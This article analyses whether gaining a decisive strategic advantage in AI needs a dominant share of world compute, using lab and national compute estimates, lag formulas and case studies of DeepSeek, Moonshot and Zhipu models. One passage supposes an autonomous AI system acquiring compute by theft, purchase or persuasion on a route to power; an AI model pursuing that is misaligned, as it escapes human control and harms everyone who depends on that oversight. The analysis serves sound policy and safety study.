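# Does a decisive strategic advantage in AI require a dominant share of compute?

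## What the question asks and who holds the compute

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than people would rule the world or have to share it with others close behind. His answer depended on how long the step from roughly human to far superhuman ability takes. If it takes days or weeks, the leader probably finishes before anyone else has started, whereas over decades several projects probably finish at about the same time.

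Much of the later argument is also about compute, the processing capacity for AI, which analysts count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). One common view is that only an actor with most of the world's AI chips could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The opposing view is that an actor with a minority of the chips could gain one by being first to cross a threshold in hacking, persuasion or research judgement.

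The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is high in either case, and it changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require far more than the power to destroy. An actor that could destroy its rivals but not survive their retaliation doesn't have a decisive advantage. Neither does one that is much stronger than each rival alone but would lose to a coalition of them, a possibility that matters a good deal when comparing shares of compute.

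### Three meanings of "requires"

The word "requires" covers at least three claims, where a dominant share means more than half of the world's AI compute:

1. An actor needs a dominant share to reach the critical level of ability before anyone else.
2. An actor that already has the ability needs a dominant share to turn it into power over others.
3. An actor that is ahead needs a dominant share to stay ahead long enough for the lead to matter.

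A lab could easily have one of these without another. A small lab might discover a better training method and be the first to build a system that can break into almost any network, but have only enough chips to run a handful of copies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have argued about whether a leader in that position could still overpower rivals with more compute. Or the lab might have enough chips to act, but only for the few weeks before a larger rival trains an equally good system.

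All three are claims of necessity, so one workable route without a majority of compute would disprove any of them. Showing that more chips help, which hardly anyone disputes, doesn't prove them.

### What the chips do, and for whom

Labs use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a model. Experiment compute runs the trials a lab uses to learn how to build the next model. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the lab itself. Large training runs use less of the compute than most people assume. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, research and development together used only about half of the company's compute, and inference used the rest.

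Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that began shipping in 2022. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

A lab's total compute is a poor guide to how much it has for each use. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so an even split between research and serving customers would have left roughly 870,000 for research and training. Anthropic had about 1.19 million in all. It could have matched OpenAI's research effort by giving research just under three quarters of its machines and turning customers away, though a lab that depends on revenue could hardly do that for long. The split matters because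 reaching a threshold mainly requires compute for training and experiments, while using a capability at scale requires compute for inference, and a lab can have plenty for one but too little for the other.

The actor could be a company, a state, or an AI system acting on its own, and a "share" means something different for each.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, so part of the compute they hold depends on those providers' willingness to keep supplying it. Rental contracts can also shift companies' shares of compute quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's deal to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using a few months earlier.

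A state's share of compute is whatever sits on its territory or belongs to its companies, but it counts only to the extent that the government can commandeer it. An AI system acting on its own owns no compute. It starts with the inference compute its developer runs it on and has to get the rest by theft, purchase or persuasion. If such a system needs a dominant share, acquiring one has to be part of its route to power.

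### The largest holder is far from a majority

A project can have more compute than any other without having most of the world's compute, and at present the leading project is far from having most of it. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five labs with the most compute. Each lab's share is its compute divided by the world total, which is uncertain because delivered chips take time to install. The world had bought chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation lags sales by one quarter, about 16 million of these were running by then. If the lag is two quarters, about 12 million were.

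| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, Dec 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |

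The leading lab had between a ninth and a seventh of the world's running compute. Which lab led is uncertain, because the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely. The five labs together had 38 percent assuming the shorter lag and about half assuming the longer one. The rest probably goes to smaller language-model developers, people running open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and work on recommender systems, image generation, biology and robotics.

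Ownership is more concentrated than use, but no single company owns a majority either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the other half serves advertising and search as well as DeepMind. By Epoch AI's count, five competing companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

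If recent growth rates continued, one lab could eventually hold most of the world's compute. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch's illustration applies those rates to OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from a joint share of 20 percent. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches some 80 percent within five. At the same rates, a single lab starting from an eighth would need nearly five years to pass half. Epoch stresses that this is a naive extrapolation. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1 percent of gross world product, and a lab that has taken up most of the spare supply can then grow only as fast as the factories do. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since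 2024, well short of OpenAI's fourfold growth.

### The one actor with a majority is a country

The most widely repeated figures for national shares of AI compute are 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) and are shares of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in one dataset, not of all AI chips. Coverage of China is thin, and the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on clusters, warned readers to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

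Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic chip production. As of 27 October 2026, it reports that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The gap has widened lately. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces the yearly series. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

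China's share is lower when compute is counted by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in the newsletter *Weekly*. That figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings China's total to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's stock, which is about as much as OpenAI was using at the time.

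The outlook for Chinese production is worse than the current stock suggests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, but other analyses give similar figures. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, reaches the same percentages by assuming very generous Huawei output of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. On its middle assumptions, Huawei would produce less than 3 percent of Nvidia's total, falling to 1 percent. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production at 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, which is just under 4 percent, or 6 percent at most.

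The 4 percent figure compares two manufacturers, so it is not China's share of compute. Chinese firms also use Nvidia chips, and American firms also use Google's and Amazon's. Policy can also shift the balance quickly. After Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

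Peak arithmetic is also an imprecise measure of compute, because it leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. Huawei's less mature software probably makes its real position worse than the count implies. World totals also depend on the measure used. By Epoch AI's index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which plain compute grew 2.6-fold. Still, an error of a few percentage points wouldn't change the finding that the United States has a dominant share and no single company does. If a decisive advantage requires a majority of the world's compute, no lab could win one today on its own resources. The only candidate would be the American government, which would have to pool the compute that its competing companies own.

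### A ceiling or a threshold

The argument that compute limits AI capability starts from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips can match the rival only if its algorithms are ten times as efficient, and it falls behind again once the rival adopts them. Anthropic adds that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require compute, so the larger holder should also find more of these algorithms, and its advantage grows as AI systems take over more of the research. On this view, better algorithms can help a minority holder for a while, but its share of compute limits how far ahead it can get. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that if scarcity were an advantage, companies would be selling off their chips and governments would be taxing chip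 imports, but they are doing the opposite.

The case for thresholds is that power doesn't rise in proportion to compute, or even to ability. A system has to complete every step of a network intrusion to get its user in, so one that can do only nine tenths of the work gains its user nothing. The advantage then depends on who crosses the threshold first and what they do before others follow. In an example from Anthropic's own paper, if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together unaided, the Chinese government could have used it to push further into critical American infrastructure. That scenario doesn't require China to hold a majority of the chips.

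The US majority share of compute also hasn't produced a commensurate lead in models. US labs have about seven times China's compute, and Anthropic estimates that they are at least several months ahead. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* attributes the small gap to greater efficiency on weaker hardware, of which DeepSeek is the usual example. Anthropic attributes it to distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) and gaps in the export controls. If Anthropic is right, the small gap is weak evidence that a country with a minority of compute could take the lead, since distillation requires someone else's better model to copy.

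The two positions overlap. Someone who believes in the ceiling can accept that a smaller actor might cross a threshold first, and still expect larger rivals to cross it soon afterwards. A believer in thresholds can agree, but argue that the smaller actor may gain a decisive advantage before those rivals catch up. Both then need to know how long the lead would last and how much the smaller actor could do in that time.

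## How a smaller share of compute becomes a delay

Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Other levels of AI performance have become cheaper in the same way, so an actor that can't afford a capability when it first appears can often afford it later. The length of the wait depends on how much compute the actor has relative to the leader and on how fast the cost is falling.

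### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the ImageNet example to introduce a two-step model of how capabilities spread. First, an investment i buys a compute budget of b = f_h(i) arithmetic operations, where f_h depends on the price and speed of chips. Training then turns that budget into performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Together, the steps give p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time.

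Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability, such as solving programming problems, appears once performance passes some level, and can appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly.

Better efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance a given budget buys, so the largest spender can reach a level nobody has reached before (the performance effect). Pilz and his co-authors illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with an unspecified "Capability X". One round of efficiency gains brings it within the investor's reach, a second within the company's and a third within the individual's. By then the investor and the company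 are well past X.

That result assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the efficiency gains at the same time, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Large labs have raised their spending much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Large labs have also stopped publishing most details of their methods. Both changes widen the gap. But if a developer releases a model's parameters or a spy steals them, other actors get that model's abilities without training anything.

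The leader's advantage also shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on the problem now gains almost nothing. The leader gets little from further efficiency gains near such a performance ceiling, while everyone else keeps catching up.

A leader might still keep its position through winner-take-all effects. It could build its model into products that customers already depend on, use early profits to undercut smaller competitors, or shut those competitors out of the market. In zero-sum competition, a small lead is valuable in itself. A trading firm whose system is slightly faster than its rivals' can take most of the profit, even if all the systems are close to the performance ceiling.

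### From a share to a number of months

Pilz and his co-authors drew their curves only to illustrate the idea, without estimating how long each actor waits. A little algebra supplies the estimate. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by the same factor every year, and a follower with equally good algorithms always has a fraction s of the leader's compute. Let g be the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At time t the leader has E·exp(gt), for some starting amount E, and the follower has s·E·exp(gt). The follower reaches the leader's level of time t after a further delay L, where

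s · exp(g(t + L)) = exp(gt).

Cancelling exp(gt) and taking logarithms gives

lag = ln(1/s) / g.

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months over twelve years. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or roughly 3. Together the two trends multiply effective compute by about 15 a year, so g is about 2.7. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute is then about 6 months behind, one with a tenth is about 10 months behind, and one with a hundredth is about 20 months behind.

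These lags are short because they depend on the logarithm of the share. Each tenfold cut in the follower's compute adds ten months, whether the cut is from parity with the leader to a tenth or from a tenth to a hundredth.

The fraction s is the follower's compute divided by the leader's, not a share of the world's compute. OpenAI had roughly an eighth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. An actor with just over half would have about four times as much as such a lab, which on these growth rates is a lead of about six months. The sevenfold American advantage over China would give a lead of almost nine months if each country put all its compute into a single project. Observed lags are of the same order, though they reflect copying as well as compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May 2026 that open models were four months behind closed ones.

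But estimates of growth vary widely. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year in total. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that software efficiency alone may be growing tenfold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that would make total growth fiftyfold a year.

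Growth in compute could also slow, because training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of new chips, which is rising only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to training for longer. It predicts that runs will stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because longer runs wouldn't be worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that labs could once rent the chips they needed almost immediately, but further scaling requires new data centres and chip factories, which take years to build.

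The table gives the lag in months under several of these assumptions.

| Yearly growth of the leader's effective compute | A quarter of the compute | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50x (compute 5x, efficiency 10x) | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 15x (compute 5x, efficiency 3x) | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 10x in total | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| 7.5x (compute 2.5x, efficiency 3x) | 8 | 14 | 27 |
| 5x (compute alone) | 10 | 17 | 34 |
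| 3x (efficiency alone) | 15 | 25 | 50 |

The follower reaches the leader's old position by growing its own effective compute, so the lag lengthens if that growth slows. If chip stocks stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling every year, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be about two years behind.

These figures all assume that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) considers a follower whose budget in dollars never grows. It assumes that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, algorithms 2.8-fold, and the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold. The leader's effective compute then grows 14-fold a year and the follower's about fourfold. The follower needs almost two years to match one year of the leader's progress, so each such year adds about 11 months to the lag. The follower still eventually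 reaches every level of effective compute that the leader reaches.

A follower's performance can get closer to the leader's even as its lag grows. A model's prediction error falls as a power of effective compute, so each doubling of compute reduces the error by less than the one before. The gap in error between follower and leader widens at first and then narrows. Under the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, the gap peaks a little over three years after the follower's budget was enough for a leading model. An older scaling law puts the peak at about ten years. They warn that the argument is about predicting a fixed body of human text. It may not hold for systems that learn new skills by trial and error, as many current ones do.

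### What the formula hides

The formula depends on the ratio between the compute in two training runs, which can differ greatly from the ratio between two actors' stocks of chips. Labs use most of their compute for experiments and customers. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips and puts 5 percent of a year's compute into its final run, while the follower puts in 25 percent. The follower's run is half the size of the leader's, and the lag falls from ten months to three. But this leaves the follower with less compute to sell and less for experiments, so its algorithms will probably get worse relative to the leader's. Actual followers haven't concentrated their compute this much. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

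A follower can also become more efficient by copying. If its methods and data are k times as efficient as the leader's, the lag becomes ln(1/(sk))/g. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, improves efficiency several-fold, but probably not tenfold. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, a fourfold gain would cut the lag from ten months to four. The evidence is thin. One example is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

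Copying can't eliminate the lag. A follower that knew on release day exactly how a new model worked would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, and working out the method usually takes longer. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Large labs copy too, especially from developers that publish their models.

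By the same formula, a small lab with a quarter of its rival's compute needs methods more than four times as efficient to reach a given level of capability first. Methods eight times as efficient would put it about three months ahead for as long as it kept them secret. If the rival adopted the same methods, it would have four times as much effective compute as the small lab, and would be six months ahead once it had trained a model with them. So a small lab can be first, but it then has to either keep finding large improvements or use its lead before it runs out.

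The table also treats growth in compute and efficiency as independent, which they may not be. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models better algorithms as a result of compute spent on experiments. In that model, the growth rate of the task length AI agents can complete is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. If so, slower growth in compute would lengthen lags by more than the table suggests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt so strong a dependence. It examines how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under a regulatory cap on compute, and concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

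The length of the delay matters most for a follower that can't copy the leader. The LessWrong analysis of a tenfold cut in compute considers a company that must make all its own discoveries. It compares how long the company takes to get from one milestone to another with its compute frozen at the full amount and at a tenth of that amount. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and training. Progress is ten times slower at first, then partly recovers because each software improvement lets the company do more with the remaining compute. Overall, the company takes about six times as long, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

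An isolated follower would therefore need about six years to do what the leader did in one, and it would fall further behind as long as both kept going. This is much worse than the constant lag in the table. Complete isolation is an extreme case, since ideas leak between labs and researchers change jobs. The estimate also depends heavily on how fast software is improving now, which is uncertain. Still, it suggests that much of a follower's ability to keep up comes from access to other people's discoveries, and that a leader that kept its methods and models secret could turn a lag of months into one of years.

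A delay of a given number of months also means a larger gap in effective compute when progress is faster. If the follower speeds up too, the formula gives a shorter lag, because the ratio of effective compute stays the same. But training runs, reverse engineering and chip deliveries still take calendar time. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a three-month delay corresponds to a doubling. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would correspond to almost a fourfold increase, and at ten times the pace, to a nearly 900-fold increase.

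AI may already be speeding up AI research. According to Globaia's summary of an October 2026 assessment by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The estimate is rough. METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If a leader's models speed up its research and followers have nothing as good, the leader's growth rate rises above theirs and the lag grows, even if everyone's share of the chips stays the same.

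### A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper

As long as efficiency keeps improving, a small share of compute delays a capability but does not prevent it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, two actors' scores converge in the long run, even if one increases its compute exponentially faster than the other. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

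In chess, extra compute no longer matters for beating people, because a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. It still matters when one chess engine plays another, and the stronger engine can keep winning however strong both become.

The same distinction applies to dangerous capabilities. Fogelson and colleagues think some of them, such as reproducing a software vulnerability or automating a phishing campaign, make most of their harm possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold. For these, they describe restrictions on compute as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". The number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of the attacks, however, have no obvious limit. Their result is also about the long run. The gap can widen for years before it closes, and that might be more than enough time for a decisive advantage.

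*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measures how fast the hardware needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected results for more than 5,000 open-weight language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, including mathematics, science questions and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given average score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. The size needed for a score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Gundlach and his co-authors use a similar figure in their own model, assuming that the size of model a user can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest of several estimates of falling prices.

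Puri then estimated how much hardware an attacker would need to repeat some known campaigns with models of this kind. One was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum over two weeks. Others involved sending phishing emails to about a thousand employees of one company, making 100,000 fake nude images, and holding live phone conversations in a cloned voice. Puri ran suitable models on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that the United States doesn't restrict, measured the compute each task used, and scaled the results up. To allow for work the simulations left out, such as researching the victims, Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten. Ten V100s, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would still be enough for every campaign.

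The study is better evidence about the falling cost of running models than about decisive capabilities. A score of 35 percent was not a demanding target, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52, and some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Puri also assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters were good enough for the campaigns, but concedes that nobody has fully proven this. The figures leave out training, which may have required a much larger lab. The campaigns also involve fraud and propaganda, which fall far short of overpowering a rival state.

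A minority share of compute does little to restrict an actor that can download a suitable model. The compute used for a single academic experiment on protein structures could generate hundreds of millions of fake images, messages or spoken words. A government that tried to block campaigns that use such fakes by restricting chips would also have to block a great deal of ordinary research. Puri accepts that restrictions still limit threats that become more severe with scale, such as mass surveillance and drone swarms.

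If smaller actors eventually reach the same threshold, a decisive advantage depends on what the leader can do before they do. Pilz and his co-authors suggest using that time for defence. A leader whose model finds software vulnerabilities could have them fixed before weaker models can exploit them, so that followers gain less from reaching the threshold. A leader could also turn its technical lead into revenue and spend it on more chips. RAND has modelled this kind of feedback between two competing economies, tracking gaps in technology, deployment and hardware to see when a temporary lead permanently limits the other side's ability to compete.

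Building more compute is slow compared with the lags in the table. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, while a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute would be only about six months behind. So a leader that started with a minority of the world's chips couldn't build its way to a majority before rivals caught up. It would have to buy, rent or seize existing chips, or win without a majority.

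## What DeepSeek and other compute-constrained labs show

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model broadly as good as the best American models of mid-2024. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, apparently because investors thought that good AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed. A report from the Washington think tank CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, accepts that DeepSeek's technical advances were real but rejects the investors' conclusion. Other Chinese labs have since come close to the frontier under the same export controls, so we now have a fair amount of evidence about how far a lab can get with a small share of compute.

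### What the labs built, and with how much

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a general language model it had released a month earlier. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so that R1 works through a problem at length before answering. The famous cost of about $6 million is for V3. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Policy researchers Heim and Huang, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, put the number of chips at 2,000, so the run must have lasted about two months.

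The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Its links to other chips are slower, but Heim and Huang consider it about as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. The United States banned its sale to China in October 2023.

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026 in a large version, V4 Pro, and a smaller one, V4 Flash. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes several ways of saving compute, three of which matter most here.

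DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a mixture of experts, a model that splits much of its network into many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, V4 Pro's main training run on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations, and a model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 33 times as many.

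Compressed attention reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. A language model normally compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In some layers, V4 merges the stored data for every few tokens into a single entry, then looks up only the entries most relevant to the current token. In other layers, it merges much longer stretches and looks up all the resulting entries. It also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed to preserve nearby detail. For a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for stored token data.

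Low-precision training stores numbers in fewer bits. V4 stores most of its expert parameters in 4 bits each. DeepSeek rounds them during the later stages of training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. On existing chips, the 4-bit format saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. DeepSeek thinks future hardware could make these operations a third more efficient.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, has scaled up much the same approach. Its Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the model card, *Kimi K3*, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. NVIDIA reports that Moonshot used 4-bit parameters from fine-tuning onwards. The third lab, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August.

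Counting a whole company's chips is harder than counting those in one training run. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H100s, 10,000 were H800s and 30,000 were H20s, which are much weaker for training. The two companies also had 10,000 older A100s. Heim and Huang cite reports of 50,000 H800s, which would be considerably more powerful than the mix SemiAnalysis described. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 and ended the year with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so it must have started with over 400,000. On either estimate, DeepSeek had less than an eighth of the compute OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

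Even estimates of this quality are hard to find for Moonshot and Zhipu. All Chinese companies together owned about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and these two labs had to compete for them with much larger firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about 6% of the $1.63 billion that SemiAnalysis estimates DeepSeek and its parent spent on servers, although Zhipu has since raised money on the stock market.

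### How close they came

DeepSeek's own report puts V4 Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models on standard reasoning tests, where it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) puts V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

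CAISI's method comes from the analysis of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability. It put the estimates on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 Pro means its odds are about 12 times as high, so if V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

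The two estimates differ mainly because they rest on different tests. V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, with scores of 96 or 97 percent against 96 to 100. It did much worse on three tests that DeepSeek's report leaves out:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
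| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The ARC-AGI-2 tasks and PortBench aren't public, so a developer can't easily tune a model to them. A lab that optimises for well-known tests will look closer to the frontier on those tests than elsewhere.

However, readers may suspect bias when an American agency evaluates a Chinese competitor. An anonymous commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggests the uncharitable reading that American models do best on tests only the American government can run, and wouldn't be surprised if a Chinese evaluation reached the opposite result. This objection fully applies only to PortBench. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks belong to a private foundation, and CAISI describes the hacking challenges as public. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's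 reported score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly.

The weighting is more open to question. CAISI gives each of five domains equal weight, so abstract reasoning, for which it lists one test, counts as much as mathematics, for which it lists three. A suite with more mathematics would have shown a smaller gap. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate, though it involves a fair amount of judgement, and DeepSeek's figure of three to six months is probably too low for general ability.

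CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later applied the same kind of analysis to Zhipu's model. It found the model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier, with a somewhat shorter lag in hacking. Zhipu had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, the model scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

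Kimi K3 looked the strongest of the three at release. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, placed it third in the world in July. By September it had dropped to ninth because American labs had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

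The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or tool use, and that none seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. From a mix of results, the blogger estimated K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in a similar way to CAISI's. The estimate put K3 between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it.

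Epoch AI's own figures, which cover more models, show an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. That average is close to the roughly nine months that the lag formula gives for a sevenfold American advantage in compute.

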